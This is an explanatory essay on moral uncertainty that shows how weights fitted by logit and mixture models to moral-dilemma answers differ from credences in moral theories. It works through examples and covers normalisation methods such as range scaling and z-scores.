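# Fitted weights on moral theories: credence, response noise and the scaling of value between theories

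## Moral credences, choice models and why people fit one to find the other

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right, rather than about the facts of a case. A person can know exactly what will follow from telling a lie and still not know whether the lie is wrong. Philosophers describe such a person as having a *credence* in each of several moral theories, meaning a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the theory is correct. Choice models, which come from economics and psychology, are statistical models that relate the options people face to the options they pick. Researchers fit them to data to estimate how much each feature of an option affects people's choices. Several groups have now fitted choice models to people's answers in moral dilemmas and reported a weight for each moral theory or principle. A reader could easily take such a weight for a credence.

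### Acting on credences

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with the example of Alice, who has £20. She could spend it on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts but not whether she must give the money away, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Her credences are spread over rival moral theories about those obligations, and they sum to 1. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think all their arguments would still hold if the credences were imprecise.

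Each theory also evaluates options by their *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing them according to that theory. Some theories only rank the options. Others also give amounts, so that one option can be slightly better than a second and far better than a third, and these amounts can be represented by numbers, much like degrees of temperature. MacAskill (2014) states the condition exactly in *Normative Uncertainty*, the doctoral thesis behind much of the book: if a function CW represents such a theory, then so does a × CW + b, for any positive a and any b. The zero point and the size of the unit are therefore arbitrary, but ratios of differences are meaningful.

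The best-known rule for acting on credences is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli have defended versions of it, as have MacAskill and his co-authors. For an option A and theories T₁, T₂ and so on,

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

where C(T₁) is the credence in T₁ and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to T₁. The agent picks the option with the highest total.

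*Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, an introductory essay, gives the example of Devon, who is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry and would enjoy the fish about twice as much. He has credence 0.25 in a theory on which fish suffering matters and 0.75 in a theory on which it doesn't. The fish curry scores −90 on the first theory and 10 on the second, while the tofu curry scores 5 on both. The expected choiceworthiness of the fish is 0.25 × (−90) + 0.75 × 10 = −15, against 5 for the tofu, so Devon should buy the tofu, even though he thinks there is a 75% chance that the fish is the better choice.

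Devon would have bought the fish if he had simply followed the theory he believed most. Some philosophers have defended that policy, and others, among them Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that a person's uncertainty about basic moral principles affects what she ought to do. MacAskill and his co-authors answer with an analogy. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth decimal digit of π should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7, even though the answer is a necessary truth and not a matter of chance. They see no reason to treat moral propositions differently. A woman who wonders whether chickens are persons may not know whether she is unsure about chickens' minds or about what personhood means, and it would be odd if she had to find out before deciding.

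### The problem of a common unit

Devon's sum assumes that the theories' scores are in the same unit. Suppose someone rewrites the fish-counting theory in units ten times as large, so that its scores become −9 for the fish curry and 0.5 for the tofu. The theory itself hasn't changed, but the expected choiceworthiness of the fish is now 5.25 and that of the tofu 3.875, so the verdict changes from the tofu to the fish.

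The rewriting isn't possible in Devon's case because both theories assign the same value to human pleasure, so ten units of human enjoyment on one are ten units on the other. In general, the rule needs a *comparison factor*, k, for each theory, which converts one unit of that theory's scale into a common scale. Each term of the sum is then credence × k × choiceworthiness. Philosophers call fixing k an intertheoretic comparison.

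Many pairs of theories lack a shared yardstick like Devon's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes an agent who can save five people by killing one and divides her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. Which option has the higher expected choiceworthiness depends on whether four net deaths are worse according to utilitarianism than one forbidden killing is according to the other theory. It is hard to see what could make either answer true, particularly since at least one of the theories is false.

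Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden have concluded that nothing could settle how value on one moral theory compares with value on another. MacAskill and his co-authors disagree, but they set out the sceptical case, which rests partly on examples. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism (the view that benefits to the badly off count for more) are close relatives, yet there seems to be no principled way to say whether the prioritarian is adding value to the gains of the poor or subtracting it from the gains of the rich. Hedden himself argues from a case with two theories, one on which total happiness matters and another on which average happiness matters, with one unit of total set equal to one unit of average. A policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve the average. If everyone starts at one unit of happiness, the total rises by 6 billion units while the average falls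 by half a unit. Maximising expected value across the two theories then favours the policy unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% sure that the average is what matters, which Hedden finds crazy. Changing the unit does not help, because it only moves the population sizes at which one theory outweighs the other.

The most general argument against comparing units of value between theories concerns what the numbers represent. If a theory's numbers only record how it ranks options and gambles over options, its unit is arbitrary, and it is meaningless to ask whether that unit is bigger than another theory's.

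In reply, MacAskill and his co-authors point to comparisons that people make easily. If two utilitarians agree about humans and differ only on whether animals count, it is natural to assume that both give a human life the same value. People also say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination, and they appear to mean something by it. These examples seem enough to show that some comparisons make sense, but they help much less with theories that disagree about what kind of thing matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an approach built on common ground has no obvious way to compare a utilitarian theory with a Kantian one. Other philosophers impose a common scale by a statistical rule, such as giving every theory the same spread of values.

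A particular person may use a rate of exchange between lives and broken rules, whether or not a true rate exists, and a researcher modelling that person's answers will need to include the rate they use.

### From utilities to probabilities

People who meet the same dilemma twice do not always give the same answer, so a model in which everyone reliably picks the better option would fail at the first inconsistency. Choice modellers deal with this by splitting the utility of each option into a part V that depends on what the researcher has described and a random part, and supposing that the person picks whichever option has the higher total. If the random parts follow one particular bell-like distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the probabilities take a convenient form. Economists call it the *logit* model and psychologists the *softmax*. With two options, A and B,

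P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [V(A) − V(B)]))

This is the logistic curve when plotted against the difference in utility, an S-shape that passes through one half where the two options have equal utility. With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is its exp(βV) divided by the sum of exp(βV) over all the options.

The number β is the *inverse temperature*, and temperature is 1/β. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, a primer for psychologists, describes β as a single number, fitted across a whole experiment, that captures how noisy one person's choices are and sets how steep the curve is. If A is better than B by 2 units, the person picks A with probability 0.55 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.98 at β = 2. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that every option becomes equally likely as β falls to zero, and that the probability of choosing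 the better option approaches 1 as β grows without limit.

*Response noise* is the variation that β absorbs, and it can have causes other than carelessness. In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) list the causes as people's own inconsistency, relevant considerations that the model leaves out, and differences in preference between people.

Two features of the formula matter for interpreting a fitted weight. First, only differences in utility affect the choice, so adding the same amount to every option's utility changes nothing, as Heiss points out. Second, β multiplies every utility, so doubling the utilities and halving β leaves each probability unchanged. Analysts usually set β to 1 and let the coefficients absorb the scale. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though it cannot be identified from the data.

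### Why researchers fit weights to moral judgments

Some of them want to describe how people decide. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) uses answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a driverless car should save. The model breaks the twenty characters in the dilemmas down into abstract features, such as being young, old or a doctor. It represents a respondent's moral principles as weights on those features, which the researchers infer from a small and noisy set of choices. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) also applies a softmax model to Moral Machine data. The researchers trained a neural network on the same judgments as a benchmark, looked at where it disagreed with the simpler model, and added features that closed much of the gap. The weights in this work mostly attach to features of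 people and situations, not to whole theories, but the fitting method is the same. For this purpose, a weight has to help predict and explain the answers, but it need not be anyone's degree of belief.

Others want numbers to use in AI systems. In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed that designers make AI systems uncertain about morality instead of building in one contested theory. According to Martinho and colleagues, he borrowed MacAskill's framework, in which credences are the probabilities assigned to moral theories being correct. Combining the theories' verdicts is not hard to program. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports a system that merges the outputs of models built on several normative theories by maximising expected choiceworthiness. The system agreed with commonsense morality better than a single model did, but the part of the evaluation that relied on human judges used at most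 16 pairs of sentences, and none of the evaluation covered hard dilemmas.

Bogosian's proposal leaves open where the credences should come from. Martinho and colleagues estimate them by fitting a choice model to the answers in a policy experiment. To do so, they redefine a theory's credence as the share of the population that adheres to it. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, likewise treat credences as a proxy for the proportion of people who endorse each theory, but allow that a credence can also express one person's confidence. They make this idea part of a longer pipeline, in which researchers collect judgments on simulated dilemmas, derive a reward function for each person, and combine these into the reward that an AI agent pursues.

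They worry about how a robot should then use the survey figures. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital that must choose between an unconscious patient and a store of scarce insulin. They argue that a robot with little time and computing power forecasts consequences badly, so it should rely less on a consequentialist theory than the survey figures suggest. That is a sensible point about how to adjust a credence, but it applies only if the survey figures are credences.

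### A respondent with known credences

In an invented case the true credences are known, so we can check fitted weights against them. Suppose a respondent answers several questions about whether to break a rule to save n lives, where n varies between questions. Her credence is 0.6 in a theory that counts lives and 0.4 in a theory that counts rule violations. Breaking the rule scores n on the lives theory and −1 on the rules theory, for one violation. Keeping the rule scores 0 on both.

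The common scale is in lives, and she treats one violation as equal to 5 of them. The comparison factor is therefore 1 for the lives theory and 5 for the rules theory. The expected choiceworthiness of breaking the rule is

0.6 × n − 0.4 × 5 = 0.6n − 2

and she is indifferent at three and a third lives. She answers by this rule, but noisily, with β = 0.5. Her probability of saying "break it" is then 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.3n − 1))), which gives the following.

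| Lives saved (n) | Expected choiceworthiness of breaking the rule | Probability that she breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.88 |

The analyst's task is easier here than it would be with real respondents, who may not weigh theories against each other at all. This respondent weighs them by exactly the rule that philosophers recommend, her credences never change, and her noise has exactly the form that the softmax requires. She will also answer any number of questions, so the analyst can estimate the probabilities in the right-hand column as precisely as desired. But the analyst sees only the dilemmas and her answers, not the 0.6, the 5 or the 0.5 that produced them. Can the analyst recover the 0.6 from this information?

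## First step: find out which of three numbers is being called the weight

Whether the analyst can recover the 0.6 depends on what the fitting program returns, and researchers use the word "weight" for three quantities. A *coefficient weight* multiplies a theory's values inside a single softmax. A *mixture share* is the probability that an answer, or a respondent, follows only one given theory. A *posterior model probability* is the analyst's probability, given the data, that a respondent follows the theory. Mixture shares and posterior probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 across theories, and researchers often rescale coefficient weights so that they do too. A table of results can therefore look the same whichever quantity it reports, so the reader has to check the formula to tell which one it is.

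### Coefficient weights

Suppose a respondent chooses between options A and B, and let Δuᵢ be how much better A is than B according to theory i, in that theory's own units. The coefficient model is

P(A) = logistic(θ₁Δu₁ + θ₂Δu₂ + …)

where logistic(x) is short for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and the analyst estimates the coefficients θ. Every theory contributes to every answer.

The "Hybrid" model in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* has this form. The value of saving a group of pedestrians is the sum of the utilities of the people and animals in it, minus one penalty if the car has to swerve to save them and another if they are crossing illegally. The researchers estimated all 22 numbers by logistic regression. The combined model predicted 75.6% of choices correctly, against 71.9% for the utilities alone and 63.0% for the penalties alone, so both the utilities and the penalties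 seem to matter to people's answers. The swerving penalty is the same sort of number as the utility of a doctor or a dog, and it would be odd to read it as a probability that swerving is wrong.

What would θ mean for a respondent who does have credences? If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, then for her the difference between the options is c₁k₁Δu₁ + c₂k₂Δu₂ + …, where cᵢ is her credence in theory i and kᵢ its comparison factor. Her noisy choices follow logistic(β × that sum). This has to equal the analyst's formula for every question, so

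θᵢ = β × cᵢ × kᵢ

For the invented respondent, the coefficient on the lives theory is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3 per life, and the coefficient on the rules theory is 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.0 per violation.

The analyst can get both numbers from her answers by taking log odds, the logarithm of P / (1 − P). Her log odds of breaking the rule are −0.7 with one life at stake and 0.5 with five. The four extra lives add 1.2, or 0.3 each, and subtracting 0.3 for the single life from −0.7 leaves −1.0 for the violation. Because every question involves exactly one violation, the 1.0 would also include any general reluctance to answer "break it". This respondent has none, but an analyst working with real people would have to vary the number of violations to find out.

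The data therefore identify the two coefficients, 0.3 and 1.0, and their ratio, which means that one violation offsets three and a third lives. But they don't identify the three factors inside each coefficient. Each row of the table describes a different person, with k set to 1 for the lives theory throughout.

| Credence in the lives theory | k for the rules theory | β | θ per life | θ per violation |
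|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The person in the top row is nearly sure that only lives count, but she thinks that if the rules theory is right, a violation is as bad as 30 deaths. The person in the bottom row mostly believes the rules theory and thinks a violation is less bad than one death. Whatever the number of lives, the two are equally likely to give any particular answer, so more questions of this kind could not tell them apart. Every credence c strictly between 0 and 1 has such a row, with β equal to 0.3/c and k equal to c / (0.3 × (1 − c)).

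A similar compensation occurs in models of ordinary uncertainty about facts. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) fitted a softmax to simulated choices between gambles, with a sensitivity parameter that works like β. Once he had fixed the utility scale by convention, as any softmax requires, he could recover the sensitivity well. But at realistic sample sizes he could learn little from the choices about beliefs and utilities separately, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. The moral case is worse, since no agreed convention fixes k.

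Researchers often divide each coefficient by the sum of them all, which gives

wᵢ = θᵢ / Σθⱼ = cᵢkᵢ / Σcⱼkⱼ

The noise parameter β appears in every term, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. The comparison factors k remain, and their size depends on the units in which the analyst wrote each theory's values. The normalised weight on the lives theory is 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.23 for everyone in the table, including the person whose credence in it is 0.9. The normalised weight equals the credence only if every theory has the same k.

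Other ways of rescaling have the same effect. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) infers a language model's preferences over five attributes by logistic regression on its choice probabilities. It divides each attribute by its range before fitting, then rescales the coefficients so that the largest is 100. Rescaling the coefficients removes the overall level of noise, which allows a fair comparison of two models that differ only in how sharply they choose. The relative sizes of the coefficients still depend on the decision to use each attribute's full range as its unit.

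The coefficient form also doesn't show whether an undecided respondent is torn or indifferent. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that standard models of this family reduce everything a person cares about to one difference in score, and treat indecision as noise around it. Their examples are a runaway trolley that will hit either someone's mother or a thousand strangers, and one that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A person might answer both questions about evenly, the first because strong priorities conflict and the second because nothing is at stake. If the respondent in the invented case could save three and a third lives, the two theories would favor opposite options by 2 units each. The formula would give a probability of one half, as it would if neither theory favored either option.

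### Mixture shares

The mixture model puts the weights outside the logistic curve:

P(A) = π₁ × logistic(β₁Δu₁) + π₂ × logistic(β₂Δu₂) + …

Each time she answers, the respondent follows a single theory, with some noise, and πᵢ is the probability that she follows theory i. She never weighs lives against violations within an answer, so she needs no exchange rate between them. Each theory has its own βᵢ, which absorbs the unit of its scale, so the share πᵢ does not depend on k. An estimated share can still depend on how much noise the analyst allows each theory.

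Martinho and colleagues use this form when they redefine credence as a share of the population. They asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 transport policies that would raise or lower vehicle tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. Their model divides the commuters into three classes. About 14% cared only about lower tax, 65% wanted all four reduced, and 22% cared mostly about travel time. Each class also has its own coefficients for tax, time, injuries and deaths, so the study reports both coefficient weights and mixture shares. They treat each class's set of coefficients as a moral theory but decline to match any of them to consequentialism or deontology. The 65% figure estimates how many commuters want safer, faster and cheaper roads, which is quite different from a credence in an ethical theory.

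Economists call the same model a latent class model or a finite mixture of logits, and machine learning researchers call it a mixture of experts. Nowak (2026) builds one in *AllotNet* for judgments about who should get scarce humanitarian aid. It has eight "experts", each a set of weights on seven ethical criteria, and a gate that sets the experts' shares according to the participant's background. Nowak has trained it only on a synthetic population with a known structure. The fitted model recovered the order of the seven criteria perfectly but the hidden groups less well, scoring 0.671 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement, even with 98 million usable choices. The name "mixture of experts" doesn't settle which kind of weight a model contains, because a gate supplies coefficient weights if it multiplies the experts' utilities before the softmax and mixture shares if it multiplies their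 probabilities afterwards.

A share of 0.6 can mean that one person follows the lives theory in 60% of her answers, or that 60% of people always follow it. Only repeated answers from the same people can show which meaning is correct. Szabo and Modgil don't distinguish between individuals and groups when they define a fanatical outcome as one in which a theory with low credence, or with few advocates in a society, has an outsized effect on the result.

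Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) collected such answers in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. Participants judged whether a fisherman may use a new hook that does no harm unless many others use it too. They knew that nobody else would use it, but the number of people who would have liked to varied from question to question. The paper models most of the rival theories as separate logistic curves, each with its own "temperature", which works in its formula as β does here. Across six versions of the question, 55% of participants always found the hook acceptable and 18% never did. The remaining 27% changed their answer, mostly at the point where the fish would run out if everyone interested felt free to use the hook, as would be expected if they were asking "what if everyone felt free to do that?" These figures are counts of response patterns, not fitted shares,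 but they describe a division between people.

### Telling them apart by raising the stakes

The two forms make different predictions when one theory's stakes become very large. A second respondent's answers follow a mixture, in which she uses the lives theory 60% of the time and the rules theory 40% of the time. For both theories β = 0.5, and a violation is again worth 5 on the common scale. Her probability of breaking the rule is 0.6 × logistic(0.5n) + 0.4 × logistic(−2.5).

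| Lives saved (n) | Coefficient model | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

In the coefficient model, enough lives will outweigh any fixed number of violations, so the probability of answering "break it" climbs towards 1. In the mixture model, extra lives don't change the answers that follow the rules theory. The curve levels off at 0.63, slightly above the share of 0.6, because she sometimes answers "break it" by mistake when following the rules theory. *Moral judgment reloaded*, a validated set of moral dilemmas, rests partly on the same reasoning, that saving more people should make a utilitarian answer easier but the number is irrelevant to a purely deontological judgment. The number of people saved in its dilemmas ranges from five to thousands, which is wide enough for a test of this kind.

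Questions with small stakes are nearly useless for telling the two respondents apart. An analyst who asked only about one life and five lives could fit a coefficient model exactly to the mixture respondent's answers, with 0.18 per life and 0.57 per violation, because two coefficients can always match two probabilities. The error appears only at 20 lives, where the fitted model predicts a 0.96 probability of "break it" and the true probability is 0.63. Twenty answers at that level would be enough to distinguish the respondents. The probability that all twenty are "break it" is 0.87 for the original respondent and about 0.0001 for the mixture respondent.

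*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) reports something close to a stakes test. The researchers asked 451 people whether a driverless car should sacrifice its passenger to save pedestrians, and varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Average approval was 23% for one pedestrian and rose to levels consistent with the 76% found in an earlier study. A mixture predicts a ceiling well short of 100%, with roughly a quarter of people refusing the sacrifice at any number. But the two end points alone can't establish a ceiling, because a coefficient model with 0.024 per life also passes through 23% at one life and 76% at 100, and it predicts 97% at 200. Distinguishing the two models requires knowing whether approval had stopped rising well before the largest number.

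A curve can also level off because a respondent sometimes answers at random. For random answers to hold the curve down to 0.63, they would have to make up 74% of the total, and the respondent would then also say "break it" 37% of the time when breaking the rule would result in 20 more deaths. Under the mixture model, that figure is 3%, so a few questions on which both theories agree will distinguish the two explanations. Diminishing value is harder to rule out. If the respondent thinks the hundredth life adds much less value than the first, a coefficient model that includes this can also produce a flat curve. The test therefore depends on how accurately the analyst describes the way each theory values large numbers of lives.

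Another approach is to offer participants a compromise. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, described a war in which bombing civilians would end the fighting sooner and save a larger number of soldiers. Most versions of the question allowed intermediate answers, such as bombing some civilians to save some of the soldiers. A person who follows one theory at a time should choose an extreme, either killing no civilians or minimizing total deaths, depending on the theory. Of the 1,745 participants, 71% made compromise judgments in at least one condition. These were probably not slips, since 85% of those who compromised did so at least three times.

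These answers are good evidence that people weigh the two considerations within a single judgment. They are also evidence against the simplest coefficient model, in which value rises in a straight line with lives, because the best option would then nearly always be one of the extremes. Guzmán and colleagues instead fitted a function with diminishing returns to each kind of life. Its weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither group had chosen the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. The weight makes more sense as the importance of civilians' lives in that situation than as credence in a moral theory, because it would be strange if learning that the soldiers were volunteers had raised participants' credence by a third.

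Both forms can also be wrong. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five language models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. They ran the models without step-by-step reasoning and read the probability of each answer from the model's output distribution, so the results contain no sampling error. Each of the 60 sets of choices covered every pairing of seven moral principles. In 36 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the more probable answer in every pair. Only 13 sets were consistent with answers drawn at random from several rankings.

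The test for several rankings allows any random utilities, including those of an ordinary softmax and of a mixture of softmaxes, so the 47 sets that failed it fit neither a coefficient model nor a mixture model in the plain forms given above. One source of trouble was the order in which the two violations appeared. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the pattern of failures, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

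When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models passed both tests and had nearly identical rankings. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings found in the individual sets. An analyst who fits weights to pooled answers could report an order of moral priorities that matches none of the actual sets of choices. Nowak describes a related danger with people. If their preferences depend on something the fitted model leaves out, a single fitted utility works like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot. It can then rank first an option that harms a minority.

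### Posterior model probabilities

The third quantity describes the analyst's evidence. Suppose the analyst considers just two hypotheses about a respondent: she follows the lives theory, or she follows the rules theory. The theories disagree on every question, and whichever one she follows, she gives its verdict with probability 0.7. If a of her answers match the lives theory and b match the rules theory, Bayes' rule gives

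odds for the lives theory = prior odds × (0.7 / 0.3)^(a − b)

The respondent from the invented case breaks the rule 62% of the time on questions about five lives, so breaking it in 13 of 20 answers would be an ordinary result for her. The difference between a and b is then 6. With even prior odds, this gives odds of about 161 to 1 that she follows the lives theory, a posterior probability of 0.994. If she answers 100 questions and breaks the rule in 65 of them, the difference is 30 and the odds are about 10¹¹ to 1. She breaks the rule in 65% of her answers both times, so she is just as divided as before, and only the amount of evidence has changed. A mixture share fitted to either set of answers, with the 0.7 held fixed, would be 0.875.

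The exponent contains the difference between the counts, not their ratio, so a long questionnaire can produce extreme odds from a nearly even split. If someone sides with the lives theory in 506 answers out of 1,000, the odds that she follows that theory are about 26,000 to 1. Neither hypothesis describes her well, because each predicts a split of about 700 to 300. The posterior probability only shows which of the two fits her answers better.

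The choice of questions matters as much as their number. With two lives at stake, the respondent from the invented case breaks the rule 40% of the time. If she does so in 40 of 100 answers, the odds are about 23 million to 1 that she follows the *rules* theory. An analyst who asked her about five lives and one who asked about two would reach opposite conclusions with near certainty, although her credence is 0.6 throughout and she follows neither theory on its own.

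Mixture models also contain posterior probabilities, which software often reports. An analyst who estimates population shares of 0.6 and 0.4 can use them as prior odds of 1.5 to 1 for each new respondent. If 13 of a respondent's 20 answers match, the odds rise to about 242 to 1. The output may list 0.6 as the size of the class and 0.996 as the respondent's probability of belonging to it, and a careless reader could call either number that respondent's weight on the lives theory.

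Analysts also use posterior odds to choose between whole models. To decide how many classes to allow, Martinho and colleagues compared models with one to four classes on the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A difference in this score gives approximate posterior odds. The four-class model scored 1361 and the three-class model 1370, so the odds were about 70 to 1 in favour of four classes. The researchers chose three anyway, because four were too many to interpret and improved the fit only modestly. That was reasonable, but it means the shares of 0.14, 0.65 and 0.22 depend partly on what the researchers found convenient to describe.

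With very large datasets, such odds are almost useless as a guide to importance. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, which drew on about 15 million judgments, warns that at this size the usual criteria will always favour the more complex model, even when it predicts each answer only trivially better. In the paper's own comparison, a neural network with more than three thousand parameters beat the 22-parameter Hybrid model on a criterion meant to penalise complexity.

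With small samples, posterior odds can favour one account of moral choice over another even when both fit the data. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested 28 people against two accounts, one in which a person has a fixed moral ranking but sometimes answers against it, and one in which her preferences themselves vary between occasions. Every participant's choices were consistent with both, but Bayesian model selection favoured varying preferences. This is useful evidence about how people make moral judgments, but the resulting probability is the researchers' confidence in an account of choice and doesn't measure how strongly any participant believed a moral theory.

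## How the units of each theory decide its weight

Each coefficient is the product βck, so counting lives in fives instead of ones multiplies the lives coefficient by five, even though the respondent and her answers stay the same. An analyst who then reads the normalised weights as credences has compared the theories' units, often without noticing.

### One set of answers, four weights

The respondent in the invented case has coefficients of 0.3 per life and 1.0 per violation, which give the lives theory a normalised weight of 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.23. Suppose the analyst divides every number of lives by 5, so that the predictor runs from 0 (nobody saved) to 1 (five people saved). The coefficient on lives becomes 1.5. Her log odds of breaking the rule to save ten people are still 2 (0.3 × 10 − 1 before the change and 1.5 × 2 − 1 after it), and all other predictions also stay the same, but the weight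 on the lives theory rises to 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60. If the questionnaire goes up to twenty lives and the analyst divides by 20, the weight is 6 / 7 = 0.86.

Many analysts standardise their predictors instead, subtracting each predictor's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Some questions must then involve saving people without breaking a rule, because a predictor that never varies has a standard deviation of zero. Suppose the number of lives runs from 1 to 5, each equally often, and half the questions involve a violation. The standard deviations are then 1.41 lives and 0.5 violations, the coefficients become 0.42 and 0.50, and the weight on the lives theory is 0.46. Subtracting the means only adds a constant to the log odds, so the predictions again stay the same.

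| Unit of the lives theory | Unit of the rules theory | θ on lives | θ on violations | Weight on the lives theory | Lives per violation if the weight is a credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 life | 1 violation | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 5 lives | 1 violation | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 5 |
| 20 lives | 1 violation | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 20 |
| 1.41 lives | 0.5 violations | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 2.8 |

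The last column shows the comparison implicit in each row. For example, reading the 0.86 as a credence assumes that a violation is as bad as twenty deaths.

The 0 to 5 range gives her true credence of 0.6 because she happens to treat one violation as equal to five lives, so k = 5 matches the top of the range. Nothing in her answers justified choosing that range. The person who is 0.9 sure of the lives theory and thinks a violation is as bad as 30 deaths gives the same answers, so the analyst would report 0.60 for her too. A 0 to 30 range would give 0.90 for both. In general, a range from 0 to R gives a weight of 0.3R / (0.3R + 1), so the analyst can produce any weight between 0 and 1 by choosing R. For example, R = 330 gives 0.99.

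### Range scaling and Lockhart's principle

Dividing by the range is a routine step in data analysis, where it is called min-max scaling:

u′ = (u − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

Ted Lockhart proposed the same operation to solve the problem of comparing moral theories. His Principle of Equity among Moral Theories treats the best available option as equally right on every theory and the worst as equally wrong. He defended it by analogy with democracy, in which every qualified voter counts equally, however strongly they feel. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this works like range voting, where each voter scores the candidates between fixed limits and the highest total wins.

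The analogy rests on what MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call the principle of equal say: two theories with equal credence should have equal influence on the decision. Without such a rule, the choice of unit can let one theory determine nearly every decision, as total utilitarianism did in Hedden's example. They add that the bias reverses if total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, and the average view then decides almost everything, even for someone who mostly believes the total view.

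The main objection to Lockhart's rule, which he applied separately to each decision, is that the scale depends on which options are available. In the invented case every question has two options, so the gap between them is always 1 on both the lives theory and the rules theory. The expected choiceworthiness of breaking the rule is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, whether it saves one person or a million. Someone who followed Lockhart would break the rule with the same probability in every question, but the respondent's probability varies.

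Scaling each decision separately can also make a person's choices cyclic. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe an agent with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three theories. The first theory ranks three options C, B, A from best to worst, the second ranks them A, C, B and the third B, A, C. When only two options are available, every rule of this kind picks the one ranked higher by theories with more total credence. B therefore beats A with 0.7, C beats B with 0.7, and A beats C with 0.6.

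The usual reply is to scale once, across all the decisions the person might face. This removes the circularity and lets a decision matter more on one theory than on another, as a small lie presumably does for a Kantian. Dividing by the range of a whole questionnaire is similar, with the questionnaire standing in for all possible decisions. However, one extreme question then sets the scale. Adding a question about a thousand lives to a questionnaire that otherwise stops at five raises the weight on the lives theory from 0.60 to 0.997.

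MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord make a similar objection to the philosophical version. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. If the two theories are given equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. She must then tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

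A wide range weakens a theory in a decision but inflates its credence when an analyst infers credences from answers. On Sophie's scale, the wide utilitarian range makes each life count for little, so the absolutist theory wins when she decides from her credences. If she lies to save four relatives, an analyst using the same scale can explain her answer only by inferring that her credence in the absolutist theory is below one in two billion.

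### Standardising and variance normalisation

Andrew Sepielli objected that Lockhart's rule was arbitrary, because theories could be made equal in the gap between the best option and the average instead of the gap between the best and the worst. Amartya Sen had made much the same point about comparing people's utilities. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord answer that some of these rules are demonstrably unfair. Equalising the gap between best and average, for example, gives more influence to a theory on which most options are about equally good and a few are terrible than to its mirror image, on which most are about equally bad and a few are wonderful.

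Their own choice is to equalise the variance, which is the same as replacing each theory's values with standard scores:

z = (u − mean of u) / (standard deviation of u)

They sum up the method as "compare them via their z-scores". A statistics program also applies the z-score formula when an analyst asks for standardised predictors.

They give two main arguments for it. The first measures a theory's influence by how far it is from indifference. Take two options and plot each theory as a point, with the value of option A on one axis and the value of option B on the other. Theories that are indifferent between the options lie on the diagonal and have no effect on the decision. The further a theory is from the diagonal, the more influence it has, and this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of its values. For example, a theory that assigns −4 to A and 1 to B is five times as far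 from the diagonal as one that assigns 3 and 4. To give them equal influence, we scale down the first theory's values or scale up the second's until the distances match.

This argument relies on ordinary straight-line distance. Adding up the absolute differences instead gives a rule based on the average deviation from the median, and using only the largest difference gives range scaling again. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

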